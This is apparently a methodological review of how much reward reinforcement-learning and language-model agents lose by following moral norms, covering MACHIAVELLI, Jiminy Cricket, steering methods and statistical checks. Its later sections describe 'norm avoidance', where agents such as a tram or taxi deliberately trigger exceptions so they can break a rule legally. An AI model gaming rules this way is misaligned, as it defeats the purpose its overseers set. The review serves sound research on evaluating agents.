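No episode in the Proportional Force pool contained more than one violation, so the data gave no basis for scoring three. For a high-scoring episode, the fitted utility was −21.9 with three violations and −26.2 with one, which ranked the worse episode higher. Because the utility was badly fitted, the 1.5-point loss does not measure how much reward agents give up to use proportional force. The loss could also be due to chance, given the margins of ±4.5 and ±1.1.

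### An earlier frontier with scarce time

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), an older study, shows a frontier on which agents lose reward for a different reason. The agent moves in a 16-by-16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases. It earns 1 point per delivery, and the episode ends after 50 steps. The norms are to help people, clean tiles and not break vases by stepping on them.

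In Craftax, the compliant agent gives up the reward from forbidden acts. Here, no rewarded act is forbidden, but helping someone takes steps the agent could spend on deliveries, and 50 steps are too few to walk to all 36 places and deal with them. Doubling the time limit would reduce the reward lost to helping without changing the norm.

Peschl and colleagues inferred rewards for the norms from demonstrations by two programs, one reward from each, instead of writing them. One program demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both tried to avoid the vases. The method then chose the weights using answers to 25 questions about which of two episodes was better. These answers were simulated from a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, not given by a person. Training at every combination of the ratios 1, 2 and 3 produced a three-way frontier with few dominated policies.

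Broken vases aren't one of the three axes, and their number rose with the weight on deliveries because the delivery reward doesn't count them. A policy could therefore be on this frontier and still break more vases than another policy with similar results on all three axes. In a separate test, the team left out the delivery reward and gave answers that favoured breaking vases, but the agent broke fewer as training went on. Both demonstrators avoided vases, so every mixture of their two rewards also favoured avoiding them.

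The plots of the delivery results don't include an agent trained only for deliveries, so readers can't use them to calculate how much reward the other agents gave up. The same study reports numbers for a smaller task, in which an agent has 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and earns 0.1 points for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher. The MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on firefighting. An agent trained only on 1,000 comparisons between episodes saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3. The second agent did worse on both measures, and anyone who had tested it alone would have greatly overestimated how much firefighting an agent has to give up to rescue people.

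The team also tested a range of weights on this task. Every setting above a certain weight on firefighting produced the same trivial policy, so the researchers left those settings off their plot.

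## Selecting and scoring text adventure games

Researchers who study text adventures usually choose from a large stock of games that other people wrote for entertainment. Only some of these games reward players for lying and killing, so the games researchers choose before training an agent affect how much reward it appears to give up to follow a norm.

### The 30 test games in MACHIAVELLI

Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list, and it earns points and achievements as the story goes on. Labels on the scenes record three kinds of bad behaviour:

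- violations, such as deception, stealing, spying and killing
- disutility, meaning harm to other characters' well-being
- power-seeking, which covers physical, economic and social power

The benchmark reports each kind on a scale where random play scores 100.

*AI Deception* (2023) summarises the 2023 results as showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals but also behaved unethically most often. Agents built on language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off. Pan and colleagues still concluded that agents can be both competent and moral, because some of their language-model agents earned more reward and did less harm than random play.

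These results come from only 30 of the 134 games. Pan and colleagues picked games in which reward-trained agents behaved badly, which they describe as games where points and harm rise together. This is a sensible way to find norms that agents must give up reward to follow. But because the test games were selected for the link between points and harm, finding that link in them can't count as a discovery about reward-seeking agents. The link may be weaker or reversed in the other 104 games.

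The reinforcement learning agents train on the same games they are tested on, although "test set" usually means material that an agent hasn't seen. At 50,000 training steps and roughly 100 steps per playthrough, an agent plays its game about 500 times. A language-model agent gets no practice and sees only the current scene, with no record of what it did earlier. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, an account of rebuilding the benchmark, adds that when a model fails to answer with a valid choice, the original program picks one at random. If a language-model agent earns fewer points and does less harm than a trained agent, its lack of practice may explain the difference better than ethics does.

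Newer models have played the 30 games under similar conditions. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* listed a game score of 134 and a violation score of 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with random play at 100 on both. This fits the claim that an agent can be both more competent and more moral than random play. The scores don't measure how much reward the model gave up to follow norms, because there is no second run in which the same model treated norms differently. The model also played each game only once, still without any memory of earlier scenes.

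### Conscience and steering

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a more useful comparison in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, where they restrain the same kind of reward-trained agent in two ways.

They used ten of the 30 test games, which were themselves a selection. They dropped two games for length, excluded any that lacked one of the ten most common types of violation, and kept those with the best coverage of the other types. The ten include *Battlemage*, *Slammed* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*.

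The first method is an artificial conscience, which Pan and colleagues had already used. While the agent trains, a language model predicts how harmful each available action is. If the prediction passes a threshold, the agent's estimate of that action's value drops by a fixed amount:

Q′(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − λ if the predicted harm is above the threshold, and Q(*s*, *a*) otherwise.

Immorality, disutility and power-seeking each have a separate deduction. Actions below the threshold keep their value, and during training the agent can look for routes that earn reward while avoiding the deductions.

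The second method, test-time policy shaping, leaves the trained agent as it is and steers its choices during play. It works in three steps:

1. Convert the agent's value estimates into probabilities, so that better actions are more likely.
2. Have a classifier score every action for one type of harm, such as killing, and convert those scores into probabilities that favour the least harmful action.
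3. Mix the two: π(*a*) = (1 − α) P<sub>agent</sub>(*a*) + α P<sub>classifier</sub>(*a*).

The strength α ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the trained agent and the classifier have equal influence, and at 1, the agent has none.

### One loss, two percentages

The next table shows points as a percentage of those available in each game. The oracle is an agent that uses the benchmark's true labels to avoid violations. The figures in both cost columns are this report's own calculations.

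| Agent | Points | Violations | Cost as a share of the baseline | Cost as a share of the lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained (baseline) | 29.67 | 162 | – | – |
| Artificial conscience | 27.65 | 106 | 7% | 11% |
| Steering, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 35% | 59% |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 47% | 80% |
| Steering, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 60% | 100% |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 56% | 94% |
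| Random play | 11.98 | 100 | 60% | 100% |

An agent that picks actions at random gets 12 points, 40% of the baseline's score. On the first scale, which includes those points, an agent steered at half strength seems to keep about half of its ability. On the second scale, which starts from the random agent's score, half-strength steering removes four-fifths of what the agent gained by training. The second scale is better here because an agent can get the first 12 points without training.

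The second scale is still unreliable when the baseline barely beats random play. Mujtaba and colleagues tested a small language model, LLaMA 2 7B, which scored 12.84 points with an ordinary prompt and 12.39 with an ethical one. The 0.45-point loss is 3.5% of the ordinary-prompt score, but 52% of that score's lead over random play (calculated here). The ethical prompt, as printed in the paper, also leaves out the instruction to maximise points.

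The violation column should be read as carefully as the cost columns. The reward-trained baseline's score for killing averages 162, but its standard deviation across the ten games is 190, so the standard error is about 60 (calculated here). That average exceeds the random agent's by only about one standard error. With ten different games, even from the same 30, the baseline might have scored no higher for killing than a random agent.

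At the same violation score of 106, agents give up 2 points with the conscience and 10.5 with weak steering. At least 8 of those 10.5 points are therefore not needed to reach that score.

Half-strength steering has fewer violations than the conscience, but it still isn't on the frontier. An agent that tossed a coin before each game to choose between the conscience and full-strength steering would average 19.8 points with a violation score of 100 (calculated here). Half-strength steering has the same violation score but earns 4 points less.

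The total is a slightly unfair measure of steering, though. Each agent is steered to reduce only one type of violation, and the table averages over the agents for different types, whereas the conscience is meant to reduce immorality in general.

### Steering in the wrong direction

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agents towards harm to show that their method works in both directions. This is a good test of what caused the agents to lose points. The table shows the reward-trained agent under both kinds of steering. The points are averages over agents steered for different types of harm, and the last two columns are for deception, where the baseline scores 142.

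| Strength (α) | Points, steered away from harm | Points, steered towards harm | Deception, steered away | Deception, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 92 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 84 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 78 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 71 | 159 |

Most of the loss seems to come from interfering with the trained agent at all. If it came from avoiding profitable wrongdoing, agents steered towards wrongdoing should lose far fewer points than agents steered away from it. But at a strength of 0.2 the loss is 10.5 points in one direction and 10.4 in the other, and even at 0.8 the directions differ by only 1.4 points.

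The mixing formula may explain this. In a scene with four harmless options, the trained agent might give its favourite a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Because all four are harmless, the classifier gives each 25%. At half strength, mixing lowers the favourite's probability to 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 25% = 61%, whereas the conscience would leave it at 97%. The agent then makes a move it considers worse 39% of the time, even though no norm is at stake.

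Full-strength steering ignores points completely, so it earns what random play earns. The oracle also ignores points, although its labels are perfect. Neither result measures how many points a harmless agent could earn if it also tried to win.

The deception columns show a stranger result, with agents steered *towards* deception at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 deceiving less than the baseline. This is speculative, but poor play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays badly reaches fewer of the scenes where deception is useful.

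The choice of games matters here because, where points and harm rise together, almost anything that makes an agent play worse also makes it look more ethical. A control agent that mixed random moves into the trained policy, at the same strengths, would show how much of the fall in violations comes from steering rather than from worse play.

### The case for steering

Mujtaba and colleagues argue that steering suits agents that have already been trained. A conscience has to be in place during training, which takes several hours per agent and game, and a designer who changes the rules has to retrain the agent. Steering uses classifiers trained on other games in the benchmark, and the same classifiers work in all ten test games. A designer can also target a single type of harm, and steering at full strength then reduces killing and deception more than the conscience does. The score for killing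 is 50 with steering, 102 with the conscience and 162 for the baseline. For deception, the scores are 65, 98 and 142.

The paper plots points against violations for each type of harm at different steering strengths. In most of these plots, both fall as steering gets stronger, so a designer can choose a compromise. The curves for killing and fairness are less regular. Raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the killing score from 90 to 99 and lowers the average number of points, so the stronger setting is worse on both measures. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the irregular curves to classifiers trained on few positive examples. The killing classifier catches 94% of true cases, but its published scores imply that only about 11% of the actions it flags involve killing (calculated here). Each false alarm can push the agent off a good route for no benefit, so false alarms matter for lost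 reward, although the researchers consider them a minor risk because they make agents more cautious.

None of this is an argument against correcting agents after training in general. A version that intervened only when the classifier was confident would still need no retraining and would leave harmless scenes to the trained agent. The older Jiminy Cricket experiments give some reason to expect this to help.

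### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the source code of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading publisher of the genre in the 1980s. Players type commands in these games rather than choosing from a menu of actions as they do in MACHIAVELLI, so a language model proposes candidate commands for the agent to choose from. An artificial conscience turns each command into a short sentence beginning with "I", and a second language model scores how immoral it is. If the score passes a threshold, the agent's value estimate for that command drops by 10, which nearly bans the command.

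The agents started each game at five different points along an expert's walkthrough and had up to 100 actions per episode. Completion is the share of the remaining score that an agent collected. Immorality is the sum of the severity ratings, from 1 to 3, of the agent's harmful acts towards others.

| Agent | Completion | Immorality per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| Reward-trained | 3.68% | 3.13 |
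| Conscience | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Conscience with no threshold | 3.08% | 2.42 |
| Conscience using the true labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

The ordinary conscience lowers completion by 0.04 percentage points, which is about 1% of the baseline on either scale (calculated here). Immorality falls by 39%, although the figure in the paper's text is 64%. Removing the threshold, so that every action loses value in proportion to its score, makes both results worse. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise from an imperfect classifier, a weakness that steering also appears to have.

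With the true labels, the conscience removes 96% of the immorality and lowers completion by 4% relative to the baseline. Taken at face value, this means agents can behave ethically in these games with little loss of completion.

But agents had little to gain from acting immorally. Random play already produces 88% of the reward-trained agent's immorality, so most of the harm is probably accidental and earns nothing, which means an agent can avoid it without losing points. In the ten MACHIAVELLI games, random play produces only 62% of the baseline's violations (both percentages calculated here).

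Harmful actions do earn reward further into the Infocom games. Along the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn reward are immoral, and one game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. An agent that refused every such act would probably lose much of the full score. Agents that collect less than 4% of the remaining score seldom get far enough to face that choice. Starting them partway through shows them more of the game, but any immoral steps needed to reach that point are already part of the walkthrough. "No loss" therefore means that the conscience didn't stop a weak agent from collecting its first few points.

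### Which games, again

The effect also varies widely between games, which the average doesn't show. With the conscience, completion fell in 11 of the 25 games, rose in 13 and stayed the same in one. In *Sherlock* it dropped from 4.40% to 2.30%, while in *Enchanter* it doubled from 1.79% to 3.57%. Selecting only the 11 games where completion fell, after seeing the results, would give a 20% drop in completion, while selecting the other 14 would give an 18% gain (both figures calculated here).

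Many of these differences are probably luck. In *Patronus*, Sagar retrained the agents on five of the games, using 10,000 training steps instead of the original 15,000. The reward-trained agent completed 6.55% and the agent with the conscience 5.00%, a loss of 24%. In the original results for the same five games, the conscience raised completion by 10% (both relative changes are calculated here). A rerun can turn a gain into a loss this large, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points across 25 games is too small to interpret. Sagar also warns that conclusions from agents with such low completion may not hold for more capable ones.

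Reported gains need the same caution. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) introduced an agent restricted to actions in line with social norms. The agent improved on the best earlier task performance by 4% and reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with other alignment methods. If the 4% is relative and the earlier agents completed about 3.6% of a game, the gain is roughly 0.15 percentage points (calculated here).

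Language models have since got much further. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave them the same 25 games, with up to 500 steps, a full record of their play and the option to return to an earlier point. GPT-5 reached 37.8% progress without hints and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. These figures aren't comparable with the completion percentages above, because Phan and colleagues count checkpoints on the way to finishing the game. They consider the games' own points a weak measure of progress, since designers often used them to reward exploration. This is a problem for any measure of lost reward based on those points, because an agent could lose points and still get just as far in the story.

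The models' harm scores suggest that even better players can avoid much of the harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost equal progress, at 31.2% and 30.9%, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. With hints, o3's progress nearly doubled to 60.4% and its harm score fell slightly, to 17.2. GPT-5 also got further with hints, but its harm score rose from 17.2 to 21.8. Phan and colleagues didn't test the same model with and without a norm, so they didn't measure how much progress these models would lose by refusing to do harm.

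## Checking a result of nearly zero cost

When a paper reports that an agent followed a norm and lost almost nothing, the result may be real. The experiments described so far include four ways it can happen:

- The norm doesn't bind. The unconstrained agent in Craftax almost never struck first, so it had nothing to lose from a ban on doing so.
- An equally good lawful route exists. The milk-fetching robot had thousands of shortest routes to choose from, and some of them probably missed the quiet babies.
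- The required act already pays. Pac-Man gets 200 points for eating the ghost that the hungry norm tells it to eat.
- The norm keeps the agent away from risks it handles badly. Vegan Pac-Man agents won more games than unconstrained ones, which made up for part of their lost ghost points.

The unconstrained agent's violation count shows whether the norm binds. Rosen and colleagues partly check this by excluding norms irrelevant to a scenario from its average score, because a norm that no agent could break would get full marks and raise the average. But a relevant norm can also fail to bind, so the violation count is still needed.

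### A weak baseline

A higher score under a norm can also be a sign of a weak baseline, since a fully trained agent without the norm would score at least as well as one that follows it.

Training the baseline for longer may not reveal the problem. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) tested trained Pac-Man agents in six settings, with and without rules guiding their moves. The rules were not moral norms, and a search kept only those that raised the score. With the rules, the agents scored 20% to 52% more, while extra training changed their scores by between −6% and +2% (calculated here). In one maze, the rules raised the score from 1,340 to 1,601. A norm that lowered the score by 260 points could therefore have seemed to have almost no effect if the method used to enforce it had also corrected the agent's mistakes.

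A better check is to remove the norm and continue training the compliant agent for task reward alone. If it then scores higher than the original baseline, its new score is the fairer baseline.

The same check would help in the driving simulation by Li and Okhrin, where the standard driver's crashes already lower its task reward.

### Violations that the counter misses

If a counter misses some violations, the agent looks more compliant than it is, and its score still includes the points it gained from the missed violations. Craftax's built-in achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed four cows would register one kill.

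Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, counted kills by comparing the creatures present before and after each step instead of using the flags. They tested this counter on an agent that never attacks, which should register no kills, and one that always attacks, which should register many. Any experiment with a norm could include a similar test. The counter still misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's slot within the same step.

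Published means and standard deviations can suggest that a violation counter stops at one. If every episode records zero or one violation and the mean is *m*, the standard deviation must be √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The unconstrained Craftax agent killed something in 95% of episodes, so such a counter would give it a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.22, although its true mean was about 2.2 kills. An agent that never kills more than once per episode would produce the same pattern, so a match doesn't prove that the counter is faulty, but it is a reason to ask how the counter works.

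The problem is worse when the same counter also determines the penalty during training. *MoralityGym* counts only the first push, so an agent that has pushed one person has no further incentive to avoid pushing others.

### Too few training runs

Training the same agent twice gives two different policies, so researchers repeat the training and average the results. Three runs per agent is common, and Rosen et al. and Singh et al. both used three. Testing each policy on more episodes only measures the same few policies more precisely, so it doesn't replace extra runs.

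Suppose the unconstrained agent averages 37 points, close to its score in Craftax, and the scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 1 point for both agents. The 95% interval on the gap between them is the measured gap plus or minus

*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*) = 2.78 × 1 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.3 points,

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of runs per agent and *t* is a multiplier that allows for estimating *s* from so few runs. That is 6% of the baseline. (This and the other figures in this subsection are calculated here.)

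A measured gap smaller than 2.3 points would therefore count as "no significant difference", which means only that the experiment did not detect a loss of reward. If following the norm really reduced reward by 5%, or 1.85 points, an experiment of this size would miss the loss about six times in ten.

To show that a reward loss is small, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose the largest loss they would ignore. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap, meaning the baseline's reward minus the compliant agent's, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within that margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because the method amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. The upper limit rules out a loss large enough to matter. The lower limit is useful because a compliant agent that does much better than the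 baseline suggests that the baseline is weak.

With three runs per agent and a margin of 5%, the interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the measured gap, so the gap would have to be almost exactly zero to pass. A norm that did not reduce task reward at all would pass only about three times in ten. The next table shows how many runs would raise that to eight times in ten.

| Margin | In points | Runs per agent |
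|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.85 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.74 | 32 |
| 1% | 0.37 | about 126 |

At three hours per run, as in Craftax, ruling out a 5% loss of reward would take 36 hours of processor time for the two agents, and ruling out a 2% loss would take 192 hours. If the true loss is 2%, ruling out a 5% loss takes 11 runs per agent instead of 6. Doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the number of runs, and three pilot runs give a very poor estimate of it, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

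The gap of 0.04 percentage points in the Jiminy Cricket games is a good candidate for an equivalence test.

### Obeying only the letter of a norm

Norm avoidance, described earlier, can also make compliance look free. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, defines it for norms that have exceptions. An agent avoids a norm when an exception has switched the norm off, the agent then acts against it, and neither of these excuses applies:

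- Something outside the agent triggered the exception, and no route to its goal would have followed the norm anyway.
- The exception came up on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and every other compliant route would have triggered it too.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses at once, but the thesis's own examples only work if one is enough.

In one example, a tram may break the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers, falls behind schedule, and then speeds to the next stop. It earns more reward than a punctual tram and commits no violation. Neither the extra passengers nor the delay justifies the speeding, because the tram could have left on time and arrived on time within the limit.

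To detect this, Alcaraz has the agent learn, for each action, an extra estimate of whether the norm will end up switched off. The agent is responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The tram is responsible because leaving on time would have kept the speed limit in force. If a responsible agent later acts against the norm, the method counts that against it, even though the exception formally allows it.

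Alcaraz built three versions of an agent around this idea and tested them on six small deterministic puzzles. All three first minimise ordinary violations and then minimise breaches of norms that the agent itself switched off. The simplest version then maximises reward, and behaved correctly in four puzzles. Another version also looks for a compliant route when something other than the agent has triggered the exception, and behaved correctly in five. The last version also allows exceptions triggered while pursuing a separate legitimate goal, and behaved correctly in all six. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one.

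That last comparison makes the method look more effective against avoidance than the evidence supports. In three puzzles the reward-only policy openly breaks the norm, so an agent trained only to minimise violations would have been a better baseline. The results also list the agents' paths but not their scores, so they don't measure how much reward an agent gives up by respecting a norm's purpose. The loss could be large. In one puzzle, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. The correct behaviour is to use the optimal amount and buy nothing, which means giving up the goal.

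Without such a detector, readers can compare how often the exception applies to each agent. If the compliant tram is late on 60% of trips and the unconstrained one on 10%, the compliant tram is probably making itself late.

### Agents guided by a comic strip

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) reported that agents could behave better and still earn the maximum task reward in two of three text-based worlds. They took their norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. A language model trained on the strip rated descriptions of actions as normative or not.

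Two of the agents multiply their task reward by a score based on these ratings. A third, the re-ranking agent, learns from the task reward alone but uses the ratings to adjust how it ranks the available actions. The baseline ignores the ratings. Each agent had five training runs in each world.

| World | Task reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Playground: get ready for a game | All four agents reach the maximum | For the re-ranking agent and one of the multiplying agents, about 40% of actions are normative |
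| Superhero: stop a bank robbery | All four reach the maximum | The multiplying agents nearly always use lawful means; the re-ranking agent does so more often than not; the baseline prefers violence |
| Clerk: find and stamp forms | The baseline scores highest; the re-ranking agent gets about 40% of the maximum | The re-ranking agent helps people far more than the others; the multiplying agents almost never do |

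In Playground World, agents give up no task reward to follow norms because the environment was designed that way. An agent can finish the task without misbehaving, and stopping to help a teammate doesn't reduce its reward. The behaviour score is less convincing, because Al Nahian and colleagues count an action as normative if the task doesn't require it and it doesn't make the task fail. Annoying teammates could meet that definition, so the 40% score doesn't establish that the agents were kind.

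In Superhero World, a lawful route earns the same points but takes more steps. The reported scores don't include a penalty for extra steps, so they don't reflect the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, five extra steps would reduce the value of the final reward by about 5% (calculated here).

The re-ranking agent also complied only partly with the norms when it reached its maximum score in this world, because the ratings were unreliable and depended on how crowd workers had phrased each action. On average, the model rated "shoot robbers" as more normative than not, and "go south" as more non-normative than normative.

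Clerk World is the only one of the three where good behaviour reduces the agent's task reward. Each time the agent helps someone, it loses the chance to earn the reward for one form. The multiplying agents kept more of their reward than the re-ranking agent, but they hardly helped anyone, so their smaller loss isn't evidence that agents can follow the norm while giving up little reward. The re-ranking agent, which did help people, lost about 60% of the maximum reward.

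Some of that 60% probably comes from the method. The model rated all four compass directions as more non-normative than normative on average, and a clerk has to walk around to find forms. The re-ranking formula also multiplies the agent's raw preference for an action by its rating. When the raw preference is negative, a good rating makes the action less likely. For example, a preference of −2 with a rating of 3 becomes −6. Al Nahian and colleagues note that more frequent helping doesn't explain the fall in reward late in training.

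More training runs wouldn't settle whether following norms hindered the agents in the first two worlds. Every agent there reached the maximum score, so there is little variation to average out, and any remaining hindrance wouldn't show up in the score.

### Two recent results

The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* has to cross a bridge, rescue drowning people and avoid pushing anyone off. In one test, it earned a task reward of 1,000 over 1,000 episodes, rescued people and pushed nobody off.

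The total task reward of 1,000 equals the number of episodes, which suggests that the agent gets one point for arriving and loses nothing for arriving late. If so, it could make a long detour to save someone without reducing its score. In another test, with a rule that put rescuing people above not pushing them, the agent pushed people 17 times and its task reward was again exactly 1,000. A reader would need the average number of steps per episode, with and without the norms, to tell how much the rescues slowed the agent.

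The Pinocchio thesis includes a taxi experiment with a similar result. The taxi must not speed, drive on the pavement or stop on the road. In one version of the task, it committed no violations and earned 140.5 points, the optimal reward according to Alcaraz. This is the best score possible under the norms, so reaching it shows that the taxi learned well. The experiment has no taxi without the norms for comparison, so it doesn't show whether following them reduced the reward.

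Under the scoring rules, a taxi that ignored the norms could earn at most 150 points before any deduction for time, with 50 for collecting a passenger on the road and 100 for the delivery. The compliant taxi therefore gave up at most 9.5 points, or about 6% of that maximum (calculated here).

But the taxi kept some of its points by norm avoidance, as Alcaraz acknowledges. An exception lets it speed in the evening with a passenger on board, and it loses no points in this version for waiting without one, so it waited for evening before collecting a passenger. Its score is consistent with 45 points for a passenger at a legal parking spot, 100 for the delivery, and a loss of half a point for each of nine fast steps. At the legal speed, it would have lost 9 points on those steps, for a total of 136. That would raise the maximum possible loss from the norms to 14 points, or about 9% (also calculated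 here).
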